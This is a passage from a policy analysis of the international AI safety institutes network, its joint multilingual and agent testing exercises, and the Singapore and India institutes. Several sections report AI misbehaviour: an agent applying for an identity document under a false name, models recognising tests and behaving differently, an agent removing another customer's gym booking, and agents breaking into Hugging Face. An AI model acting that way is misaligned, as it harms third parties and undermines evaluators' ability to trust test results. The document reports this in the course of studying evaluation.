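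In his June 2025 statement, Lutnick wanted CAISI to lead the government's unclassified testing and be the industry's first point of contact. Ten months later, in 2026, the White House began to take control of that work, after a quarrel with Anthropic and the arrival of models that could carry out serious cyber-attacks. The Singaporean, Indian and Australian institutes then had to deal with a center that was weaker and more secretive than the one Lutnick had announced.

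## What happened to the network that links the institutes?

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The American institute became its first chair. The network allowed a small institute to work with all the larger ones without a separate agreement with each.

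In their *Mission Statement* (2024), the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes said they aimed to advance AI safety, help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI, and suggest solutions "in order to minimize harm". They planned to research risks and capabilities, develop common practices for testing, find shared ways of interpreting test results, and involve countries at every level of development. Each of these four plans contains the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member had a specific obligation to the others.

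The members also agreed to build a shared scientific basis for assessing risk. According to NIST, they wanted assessments to be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. This shows that in 2024 the members regarded judging risk as part of their common work, though these criteria don't specify how to do it.

India has still not joined the network. The list of members in July 2026 had the same ten names as in 2024, and the official accounts of the members' meetings in San Diego and Seoul mention no Indian observers. The members did, however, plan to meet at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

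The network's prospects were uncertain even before Britain and the United States changed their institutes. A week after the network launched, Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, asked whether doubts about the American institute's future would hamper cooperation. He had similar concerns about Britain, which seemed to be moving away from requiring developers to submit their models for testing.

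### Three joint exercises

The network published reports on three joint testing exercises in its first eight months. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses those reports to record what each member did, and is the main source for the table.

| Exercise | Leaders | Models tested | United States | Singapore | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (pilot) | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Co-led and ran the language test | Co-led | No recorded role |
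| February 2025 (languages and cyber) | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Commented on the cyber analysis | Ran the main language tests | Ran its own tests in Mandarin |
| July 2025 (agents) | Singapore, Britain | Not named | Absent | Ran the tests on data leaks and fraud | Helped run the cyber tests |

American participation shrank before Lutnick created CAISI in June 2025. The United States co-led the pilot but had a minor role three months later, soon after Trump took office. The evidence for that minor role is thin, and the members may have been taking turns to lead. But the timing suggests the change of government mattered more than the reorganisation of the institute.

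The pilot tested whether several institutes could evaluate a model together. They tested an open model from Meta for academic knowledge, performance in different languages, and "closed-domain" hallucinations, which are false statements a model makes when it should be relying on a text it has been given. The Americans ran the language test in 14 languages and found that the model did substantially better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Small differences in method also affected the scores, and the next two exercises focused more on method than on the models.

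The members presented the second exercise in Paris on 11–12 February 2025, days before Britain renamed its institute. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the main part of the exercise, which tested whether models' safeguards work outside English. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages, including French, Japanese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore's institute ran them on two open models with its Moonshot toolkit. Another model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and then people who knew the language judged the same answers.

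On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, even in Mandarin and Japanese, for which developers have plenty of training data. The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. Surprisingly, the models did worse on privacy in English than in other languages.

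The judging model's verdicts differed from those of the human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones. It often failed to flag answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one example, a user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The model being tested recommended getting legal advice but also explained what condition the hair needed to be in. The judging model accepted this answer because of the warning, while the human annotator rejected it.

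Translation also caused problems. The Canadian team, which worked on Cantonese, found that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested respect for copyright, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Vij and colleagues therefore recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally. They also recommend running each test several times, since most of their results came from a single run.

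Australia repeated the Mandarin tests with a slightly different computing set-up to see whether the results changed. It relied on researchers from Data61, part of CSIRO, and elsewhere, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The third exercise, which tested AI agents, accompanied a meeting of the network in Vancouver in July 2025. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, gave two agents 156 tasks in each language, with simulated tools such as email and file search. Some tasks were openly criminal, and some exposed the agent to a hijacking attack through a file or web page. Others were innocent requests that needed care, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password.

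The better agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. These rates are much lower than those for chatbots in the previous exercise, but the models and tasks were different. An agent could also fail a harmless task because it could not use the tools properly, so the low scores partly reflect incompetence rather than unsafe behaviour. Some agents seemed to detect that the situation was artificial, which would make the test less informative. One agent complied with a request to apply for a US social security number under a false identity, while adding that such "simulations" should be used responsibly.

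The two models that served as judges this time disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 41% of the tasks, depending on the language and the judge. Disagreements were generally most frequent in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Telugu and Hindi are major Indian languages, but India had no institute in the exercise. Adan and colleagues observe that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the tools. India could read the findings about its languages for free but had no say in which tasks the institutes chose or how they scored the answers.

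Britain led the cyber part of the exercise and ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office. They gave two open models ten attempts at each of 119 hacking puzzles from two sets. To solve a puzzle, a model had to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The testers then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the models' tools made no significant difference. The choice of puzzles mattered most, as both models did far worse on one set than on the other.

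Using more computing power on the tests also brought little benefit. One model reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) on about 81% of the harder puzzles it failed, but doubling the limit hardly improved its success rate. Ten attempts gave barely more certain results than five. These findings come from only two models, and a stronger one might benefit more from a higher limit. Still, a small institute with little money for computing can use the findings to decide where to save.

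CAISI took no part, but Seah and colleagues note that the testers used CAISI's version of the harder puzzle set and the software agents it had built to attempt the puzzles. American methods therefore still reached Australia and the others.

### Who gained from the exercises?

An institute can take part in an exercise without being able to run one. Adan and colleagues distinguish designing tests from controlling the computers, software and model access needed to carry them out. In each exercise, the leading institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform. Canada, which is much richer than Kenya, also has no recorded role in running models. The researchers acknowledge that the reports may omit some work and that a country might have chosen a smaller role.

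By this standard, Singapore and Australia did well. Singapore and Britain were the only members that led in all three exercises. Australia ran tests in the last two, and in the third it also checked Singapore's scoring of the English answers and proposed new measures. Adan and colleagues estimate that 14 of the report's authors were from Australia, more than from any other member. Both countries kept contributing after the American withdrawal, and Singapore kept its leading role.

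The institutes gained experience from the exercises, but not early access to new models. The pilot and the language tests used open models, and the published reports do not describe tests on unreleased ones. The exercises also did not cover biological or chemical weapons. The hacking tests came closest to frontier risk, and most of the other work dealt with more ordinary harms such as fraud and breaches of privacy.

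Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise by October 2026. Some members continued in smaller groups. For example, the institutes of Singapore and South Korea followed up the third exercise by testing whether agents leaked data during 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026).

### San Diego and the new name

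CAISI hosted a meeting of the network's members in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The members confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became the network's coordinator. The most noticeable change was the removal of "safety" from the name, which the trade news service MLex reported in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

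The network's stated purpose also changed and is now to measure AI capabilities. In the 2024 mission statement, testing was one of several ways to understand risks and reduce harm. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network exists to build "internationally recognised approaches for measuring and evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI".

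In the British announcement, the government said that better testing would increase public trust, which would encourage AI adoption and create jobs. The announcement does not contain the words "risk" or "harm", and "safety" appears only as part of the old name. The government also said the network had brought its members together to work on measurement, although their founding statement was much broader.

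Measuring capabilities can still help reduce risk, because an institute that finds a model unusually good at hacking has learned something important about its dangers. But under the new description, a member of the network can do everything expected of it without considering whether a capability is dangerous or what anyone should do about it.

CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* interprets the change more generously, as a shift from a narrower concern with institutional safety frameworks to rigorous evaluation of both capabilities and risks. This is a reasonable hope, but the British announcement mentions only capabilities.

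In February 2026 the members published what they had agreed in San Diego. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points. For example, evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for, explain their methods so that others can repeat the test, and give estimates of uncertainty. They should also consider different languages and cultures, which was the main subject of the exercise Singapore had led a year earlier.

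One open question was whether evaluators should use "risk models", which explain how what they measure could lead to real-world harm. Some participants pointed out that not every test is about risk. A school mathematics test, for example, is not, but in 2024 the same governments had agreed to develop a common basis for assessing risk.

The United States described its aims more bluntly. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to advocate for American interests in the network. NIST also credits CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, but CAISI's predecessor chaired the network then, and CAISI did not replace it until seven months later.

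### The best-practice document

The network met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another research conference, and completed its first guidance for evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under the network's new initials, NAAIMES, is aimed at outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments. It covers tests that a computer program or another AI model can mark. Australia contributed through its new safety institute, according to the Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

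An evaluator who follows the guidance first decides why the test is needed and defines exactly what it should measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. The evaluator then looks for a suitable existing benchmark. A benchmark is of little use for comparing the best models if they all score near the top. It can also be misleading if a developer has trained its model on the questions.

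Under the guidance, evaluators should always mark different models' answers by the same criteria, but they don't always have to ask the questions in the same way. To find out the most a model can do, they may adjust the wording until the model understands the task or stops refusing, which is known as capability elicitation. They should record each change so that others can judge whether the test was fair. They should also have people check a sample of the automatic marks, which is sensible given how often the judging models were wrong in the network's own exercises.

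Much of the guidance builds on a draft from NIST, and it refers readers to that draft for more detail. The guidance is a useful starting point for a small institute, but it depends on American work.

The members left out most of the methods that matter for studying frontier risk. The guidance doesn't cover red-teaming, trials of how much a model helps its users, or "propensity" tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Apollo Research's experiment with the share trader was a propensity test. For agents, the guidance mostly refers readers to other publications.

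It also does not explain how to interpret results, although that was one of the four areas of work in the founding statement. An evaluator can learn from it how to get a reliable score for a model's knowledge of microbiology, but not how high a score should worry a government.

The members made these omissions because they expected automated tests to be among the first that new evaluators would run, and they may cover other methods later. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises papers that individual members published on some of the questions left open in San Diego. Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of only the models inside them. Canada argued for openness about methods, except where details could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer. France advised evaluators with few resources to work out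 which decision a test will inform and to begin with inexpensive checks. That advice could be particularly useful to a small institute.

### Did the new name save the network or weaken it?

The network may have been renamed to keep the United States involved. Lutnick had told CAISI to resist burdensome regulation abroad and had not mentioned safety among its tasks, so it would have been an awkward member of a network devoted to AI safety. Under the new name, CAISI hosted a meeting, supported a joint text and supplied much of the basis for the guidance. However, the official statements refer to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and do not mention a request from Washington. Britain had removed "safety" from its institute's name ten months earlier, so it may have needed little persuading.

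American membership was less important to the joint testing. The third exercise went ahead without the United States, under the old name, and was the most ambitious of the three. The members have published no exercise in the 15 months since. That gap began five months before the San Diego meeting, so the new name can't be its original cause, but it is also hard to argue that the renaming kept joint testing going. The work on guidance did continue, but other countries could have used NIST's draft without American membership, because NIST had published it.

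Some evidence supports the opposite view, that the network gave up its shared commitment to reducing risk. The wording changed, the question about risk models is still open, and the guidance is narrow in scope. But the original commitment was vague, and the members did little joint work on the gravest dangers while it was in force. The network's exercises had never included a common programme on biological weapons or loss of control, so the renaming did not end one.

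The main loss was political backing. In 2024, officials in Singapore or Canberra could cite a statement in which ten members, including the United States, pledged to help minimise harm from advanced AI. With the newer texts, they can argue better for funding reliable measurement than for funding the study of catastrophic risks.

In its next guidance, the network will pay particular attention to what UK AISI calls "agentic capabilities". If the members take that phrase literally, they may cover only how well agents complete their tasks. Governments also need to know whether an agent will do things nobody asked it to do, as some did in UK AISI's cyber tests in 2026.

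## What changed for Singapore's institute?

Singapore never renamed its AI safety institute, which kept its leading role in the network's joint exercises. In 2025 and 2026, the institute and the agencies around it mostly continued work that Singapore had begun before the UK and US institutes changed. The clearest change was in its direct dealings with the American institute. The two were planning joint projects in 2024, but neither seems to have announced one since.

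### Who does what

Singapore designated a university centre, the Digital Trust Centre, as its institute. The centre shares the institute's work with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that regulates telecoms and media and promotes the digital economy. According to Singapore AISI's *About Us*, IMDA has overall responsibility for the institute, develops baseline policy and deals with foreign institutes and governments. The centre does the technical work in partnership with IMDA. IMDA and the National Research Foundation fund the centre.

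IMDA is under the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), whose minister, Josephine Teo, signs agreements with other governments and answers to parliament. IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, works with companies on testing standards. Foreign officials who negotiate with "the institute" are therefore likely to meet IMDA staff, while foreign scientists who want to run an experiment may deal with university researchers.

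This system is only partly homegrown, though IMDA's *Redefining AI safety* (2026) contrasts it with governance models imported from the United States or Europe. By June 2024, IMDA and NIST had mapped AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework for companies, to NIST's framework for managing AI risk.

### A more practical remit

In 2024 the institute took on four areas: testing, safe design and deployment of models, "content assurance" (reducing the risks of AI-generated content), and governance. The Digital Trust Centre's *About us* still listed all four in April 2026. By mid-2025, Singapore AISI's *Our Work* listed more specific research topics, including interpretability (working out why a model gives the answers it does), machine unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model) and mathematical proofs of safety. Developers could use unlearning to reduce frontier risk by trying to remove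 what a model knows about making weapons.

By August 2026 the institute described its work differently. Its two priorities for testing were whether AI works safely across languages and cultures, and how agents behave. It had also begun to study AI's effects on society, such as emotional dependence on chatbots and "cognitive offloading", in which people leave their thinking to a machine. The main description no longer mentioned interpretability, unlearning or proofs. The centre may still be researching them, so the change is better evidence of what the institute wanted to emphasise than of what its scientists were doing.

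Britain set bias aside, but the Singapore institute's remit still includes reducing biased and culturally insensitive answers. The subject of its public testing events did change. In late 2024 IMDA and the American non-profit Humane Intelligence had more than 350 people from nine countries test four language models for stereotypes, Singapore AISI reported. In the 2026 event, participants from 14 countries looked for leaks of private data in AI applications and found that protections were inconsistent and often inadequate in regional languages. Companies were by then giving AI much more access to their files, which explains the new subject better than the British changes do.

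### The memorandum with Britain

Teo and her British counterpart, Peter Kyle, signed a memorandum on AI safety in London on 6 November 2024, three months before Kyle renamed the British institute. MDDI's *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024) sets out four areas of cooperation and mentions frameworks for sharing information and protecting intellectual property.

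The two institutes agreed in the memorandum to work together on safety research, covering safer AI systems and risk management. Neither seems to have published a joint research project under it. British staff contributed to the research agenda that Singapore organised in 2025 and updated in 2026, but so did more than a hundred other people.

On global norms, the governments promised to collaborate on international standards, possibly through the network. Both countries later worked on the network's guidance for evaluators, and Britain became the network's coordinator. But both were already members when they signed the memorandum, and they would probably have done this work without it.

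Information sharing is the hardest part to check because successful exchanges may leave no public record. The two ministries held their first Digital Dialogue in 2025, according to the UK Science & Technology Network (2026), a British government service that promotes research links abroad. The dialogue gave officials another channel, but the network's summary does not specify what they discussed. It still includes the memorandum but lists no project under it.

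The strongest evidence of a concrete result is in the last area, joint development of testing frameworks. Singapore and Britain jointly led the network's exercise on AI agents in July 2025, five months after the renaming. The two institutes do not appear to have published a joint test outside the network, but Singapore has worked with other members individually. It translated safety benchmarks with Japan, worked with Canada to check whether AI judges score consistently across languages, and tested agents for data leaks with South Korea.

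The renaming therefore did not end cooperation between Britain and Singapore, but there is little sign that the memorandum deepened it. Britain meanwhile made more ambitious arrangements with other countries. In May 2026 it signed a memorandum with Australia that covers information on frontier capabilities and makes staff exchanges possible, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. In October it renewed its partnership with Canada and included Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports (The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain: UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*, 2026).

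There is no record of a similar renewal with Singapore, although its memorandum dates from only six months after the original Canadian agreement. Two agreements are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the suspicion that the British institute shares more readily with Five Eyes countries, which do not include Singapore.

### Plans with the American institute

Singapore and the United States never announced an equivalent memorandum between their institutes. MDDI's *US Singapore Shared Principles and Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a fact sheet the two governments agreed in June that year, reports only that the institutes were "planning important collaborations" on the science of AI safety.

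Eight weeks later the plans were more definite. Scientists from both institutes would meet in September 2024 and choose projects on testing and safe model development, according to *Second U.S. - Singapore Critical and Emerging Technology Dialogue* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. NIST and IMDA would also extend the comparison of their frameworks to generative AI and explore common guidelines for red-teaming. The governments expected to hold their next technology dialogue in the United States in 2025.

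The two institutes then co-led the network's pilot exercise in November 2024, the last direct cooperation between them on the public record. There is no published list of projects from the September meeting, no record of a later joint test by the two institutes, and no sign that the dialogue planned for 2025 took place. Their staff may still have talked privately, and both institutes remained in the network.

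The timing suggests that the change of president, more than the creation of CAISI, ended Singapore's plans with the American institute. The institute was already missing from the list of contributors to Singapore's scientific meeting in April 2025, five weeks before Howard Lutnick announced that CAISI would replace it. The plans had been promising, but Singapore's work with Britain had gone further and produced joint tests.

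### The Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the research agenda from a meeting on 26 April 2025, ten weeks after Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the meeting.

No government signed the Singapore Consensus. The contributors gave their own views, not their employers', so "consensus" here means broad agreement among the researchers and officials who attended. A committee of eight scientists wrote a draft, drawing on the International AI Safety Report (a review of the science backed by 33 governments) and on existing agendas, including those of UK AISI and NIST. The participants commented on the draft in writing and in person, and the organisers revised it to keep the points on which most agreed.

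An unusual range of people took part, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and members of the British, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean institutes. Singapore had brought people from the US and China together to discuss what they might study in common, shortly before CAISI began to specialize in comparing American models with Chinese ones.

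Song and colleagues divide the research into risk assessment, development and control. If a model might help someone attack a computer network, researchers working on risk assessment would measure how much help it gives and decide what level is unacceptable. Under development, they would specify how the model should behave, train it to behave that way and verify the result. Under control, they would monitor the model once people were using it and intervene if it behaved dangerously. The agenda covers loss of control as well as misuse.

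Its main argument for cooperation is that rivals can share some safety research without helping each other compete. Boeing and Airbus, for instance, share aviation safety information. AI companies and governments could likewise share risk thresholds, the test results at which a developer must take action. The comparison is persuasive for general methods, but less so for results on an unreleased model, because those results may reveal what a company is about to sell.

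Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. It led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which is noticeably more urgent. The new agenda warns that a major biological attack using AI "may be possible within months or years". It estimates that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability, and points out that nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it.

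Bengio and colleagues made "societal resilience" a fourth area of research because prevention had failed in many cases. This area includes fixing software flaws faster, reporting incidents and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The 2025 agenda had treated resilience as a small part of control.

The section on loss of control also reflects the new difficulty of testing models that can recognise a test and may behave better as a result. When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's outputs mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo concluded its results were not reliable evidence of how well the model was aligned with its developers' intentions. Bengio and colleagues call for tests that still work when models recognise them, secure access for independent testers, and ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI systems.

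A companion report gives ten principles for managing agents. Some are well established in computer security, such as "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. Others, such as keeping groups of agents stable when they interact, depend on unfinished research.

The contributors in 2026 again came from American and Chinese companies and from several safety institutes. One was from UK AISI and one from India's IT ministry, but none were from CAISI. Ten worked for IMDA, which also provided most of the secretariat, and none were listed under Singapore's institute. The two meetings gave Singapore a prominent place in discussions of frontier risk. But a research agenda does not oblige anyone to do or fund the work, and Singapore still needed scientists who could carry it out.

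Singapore may have seen an opening when Britain and the United States stopped presenting "safety" as the purpose of their institutes. It is hard to show that this prompted the first meeting, because gathering a hundred experts takes time, so the organisers probably began before the British renaming.

### From chatbots to agents

Singapore put much more effort into application testing, the purpose of its Moonshot toolkit. In February 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation started the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations already using generative AI. The organisations came from ten industries, including finance and healthcare, according to a government press release carried by The Korea Herald (2025).

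The pilot showed that the risks often depend on the industry, the language and culture, and the exact use. A general test can miss an answer that only a nurse or a banker would recognise as dangerous. IMDA and the foundation therefore recommended that companies involve such experts from a product's design onwards.

IMDA turned these lessons into a starter kit, a guide that helps companies decide which risks to worry about in applications built on language models and how to test for them. The May 2025 draft covered four risks: false statements, undesirable content, disclosure of private data, and prompts designed to defeat the safeguards. The final version, which IMDA published in January 2026, covered five.

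A second kit, for testing AI agents, followed on 14 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*, its users check whether an agent reached the right result, which tools it used, what information it opened, what decisions it made, and whether it respected its permissions. They also look for unauthorised actions the agent could take and check that the safeguards work.

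The newspaper mentions an incident in Australia that shows why the steps an agent takes matter as well as the result. Someone asked an agent to book a gym class, and it found a weakness in the booking system and removed another customer from the waiting list.

A gym that wanted to catch this fault in advance could apply the kit's approach to a copy of its booking system. The testers would first identify the risk of an agent altering other people's bookings. They would then fill a class, add some invented customers to the waiting list and ask the agent for a place. If they checked only the result, an agent that secured a booking would pass, so they would also check the log of its actions to see whether it had opened or deleted other customers' records, and whether it had permission to do so. Finally, they would check whether the system's safeguards blocked the deletion or asked staff to approve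 it.

This kind of test brings application testing closer to testing for frontier risks. The booking agent reduced only one person's chance of getting into a gym class, but it exploited a software flaw that nobody had told it to look for. OpenAI's agents did the same on a far larger scale when they broke into the software site Hugging Face in July 2026. Still, the kit is for companies that deploy agents. The government could not use it to find out whether a new model could plan an attack on the power grid if someone asked it to.

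Companies also need to know whom to hire for such tests. In May 2026 Teo announced a scheme to accredit testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation runs the scheme and charges no fees. The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that the foundation assesses a firm's technical competence against IMDA guidelines such as the January kit, and considers its reputation, finances and readiness to operate. The co-founder of one testing firm, Vulcan, told the newspaper that many testers just run publicly available questions and jailbreaks against a client's system, which he said is "not enough". He had a commercial interest in higher standards, since Vulcan was among the first five firms accredited that October, but his point matches what the pilot had found.

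IMDA and its foundation ran the pilot and published the kits, and they consulted the institute, among other bodies, on the kit for agents. The growth of application testing therefore shows more about Singapore's government than about the institute's own research. The government also had a commercial motive that did not depend on any change in London or Washington. According to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*, MDDI wanted the pilot to help the market for independent AI testing grow in Singapore and abroad.

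### Did frontier risk gain ground?

Ministers' statements did show a change. On 2 October 2026 Teo wrote that the safeguards of frontier AI companies were important but insufficient, because criminals could turn to open models. CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* reported that she wanted Singapore to go "further upstream" and understand what advanced models can do and how they behave. She said the institute was building the ability to evaluate such systems with foreign partners and independent testers. She added that Singapore had backed an international call for stronger safeguards, which Norway and Finland initiated.

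Four days later she told parliament in writing that the government does not dismiss "catastrophic or even extinction-level" risks from AI, though it does not assume they will materialise. The government was considering tougher testing and closer regulatory oversight for essential services and other high-risk uses. Tan Kiat How, a more junior minister at MDDI, sounded calmer the next day. In CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*, he described many of the risks from agents as extensions of existing challenges, to which rules on accountability and risk management already apply.

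The institute's publications have changed more slowly than Teo's language. Its work on agents is relevant to loss of control, because an agent that leaks data while completing its task has departed in a small way from what its user intended. But its published tests deal with everyday office and customer-service tasks, fraud, and safeguards in different languages. Unlike Britain's institute, it has not published any test of whether a model could copy itself, evade human control or help someone make a biological weapon. It could be doing some of this work in secret, but Teo described it as still building its capabilities.

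Frontier risk had never been a large part of the institute's published work, so it did not become less prominent after 2025. It gained a little attention through agent testing, and much more through the Consensus and ministers' speeches. The incidents of 2026 are a more likely reason for the ministers' new tone than the 2025 renamings, because London and Washington had been moving away from the word "safety" while Singapore was using it more.

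The government has begun to add practical measures. It signed agreements with Microsoft in June 2026 and Anthropic in October, and the Anthropic agreement covers model evaluation (CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*). IMDA has set up a taskforce of more than 20 experts to protect telecoms and media companies against threats from frontier models. By mid-2027, the taskforce will produce guidelines on cyber defence and resilience that companies can use without knowing what the next model will be able to do.

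## What changed for India's institute?

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, announced an AI safety institute on 30 January 2025, about two weeks before Britain renamed its own. Unlike Singapore, which had given the title to a research centre that already had scientists and money, India had to build its institute from scratch, and it had not finished by October 2026.

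### A hub and its spokes

India began planning the institute before announcing it. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme to expand computing power, train specialists and support Indian AI models. One of its seven parts is called Safe and Trusted AI. By December 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology had consulted companies, academics, civil society groups and international bodies about the institute's scope and operation, according to its written answer to parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The MP Derek O'Brien had asked whether the institute would advise or regulate, and how the government would select its members, but the long reply from Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, answered neither question.

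The mission would set up the institute on a "hub and spoke model", with the ministry as the hub and universities, companies and other organisations as the spokes, according to *India Takes the Lead* (2025). IndiaAI, the ministry division that runs the mission, published it the day after Vaishnaw's announcement.

In May 2025 IndiaAI invited organisations to apply to become partners. Each partner would create an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell", and the hub would divide the work among the cells according to their expertise. TICE News' *India Opens Call for Partners to Build Safe & Trusted AI Ecosystem* (2025) reported that each cell needed a leader with more than ten years' AI experience and at least three technical staff, one of them posted to the ministry in New Delhi. Partners also had to pay at least half the cost of their projects and could not spend the government's money on hardware.

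This design suits work on India's many languages. If the ministry wanted to know whether a health chatbot gives safe advice in Telugu, it could assign the test to a university with doctors and Telugu speakers. The design is less suitable for testing unreleased models, because a developer that hesitates to share one with a single foreign government office is unlikely to share it with a dozen universities.

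The budget was also small. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, gives the ministry's figures for all five years. The mission has 10,372 crore rupees (a crore is 10 million), of which Safe and Trusted AI receives 20.46 crore, or 0.2%. That is a little over $2 million, a fifth of what the ministry set aside for overheads and contingencies. The American institute, which was also small, received about four times as much in a single year. The ministry may find more money for the institute elsewhere, but its original plan did not provide for a large testing laboratory.

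### Languages, bias and deepfakes

In the call for partners, IndiaAI gave the institute four tasks: promote research on Indian tools and benchmarks for reducing AI risks, write frameworks and guidelines for India, run training, and strengthen the country's "preparedness for next-generation AI systems". IndiaAI had already promised research based on Indian datasets and on the country's "social, economic, cultural, and linguistic diversity".

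The projects the mission has funded match this emphasis. It chose eight before it announced the institute. Three deal with bias or fairness, including one on bias in health care. The others cover privacy, explainable AI, algorithm auditing, risk assessment for language models, and machine unlearning.

In October 2025 the mission chose five more projects from over 400 proposals, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025). Three are about detecting deepfakes. In one of these, the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Mandi is working with a state forensic service on faked recordings and forged signatures. A fourth will produce a public benchmark for gender bias in language models that give farming advice. The fifth, Anvil, is a tool for penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to find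 its weaknesses.

Seven of the 13 projects concern bias or deepfakes. Anvil and the unlearning project are the closest to frontier risk research, but the ministry has not described either as work on weapons or loss of control.

There is a good argument for these priorities. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council (2025), an American think tank, gives the example of an AI system that advises small farmers on pests and which crops to plant. If its developers train it to be accurate on average, it may fail in extreme weather, and a confident but wrong forecast could ruin a farmer with few reserves. Testing whether the system can help build a weapon would not reveal that fault.

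The argument for also studying frontier risk is that the most capable models can harm a country that doesn't build them. Prashant Mali, a Mumbai lawyer, said in the Free Press Journal's *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents* that India may not build frontier models yet, "but India can certainly become the victim of one". IndiaAI's phrase about next-generation systems could cover such work, but neither the 2025 announcement nor the call for partners mentions cyber-attacks, biological weapons or loss of control.

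The ministry's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 rely largely on existing laws and each sector's regulators, according to *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test* (Shinde, 2026), which describes the institute's job as safety testing, standards and evaluation. The guidelines did not make the institute a regulator, and for now it has no power to license a frontier model or order a company to shut one down. Mali noted that the guidelines' voluntary measures may later become mandatory, and that the ministry had recognised that autonomous agents might require a different approach.

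### Does the institute exist?

Official descriptions of the institute's status have differed. IndiaAI wrote in January 2025 that the institute "will be set up" and in May 2025 that it "has been established". In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) wrote that the institute "is working" to build safety, security and trust.

Two months later Digital India Corporation, the government company that houses IndiaAI, advertised for a director on a temporary contract. According to the advertisement, *Director* (2026), the new director would have to recruit a team, set up the partnerships with the spokes and oversee the "finalisation of its scope of work". Applications from partners had closed ten months earlier, but the hub and spokes were apparently still a plan.

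Mali quoted a government statement of 29 July 2026 that the institute "was being established". Ayush (2026) reported in *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* that Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, said on 7 October that 13 projects were in place. Shrivastava said the mission intended to add more once the government formally constituted the institute.

The launch date is also disputed. Ray gives March 2024, but that is when the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission as a whole. The ministry was still consulting on the institute's scope later that year, so January 2025 is the better date for its announcement. No official source gives the date the institute began work.

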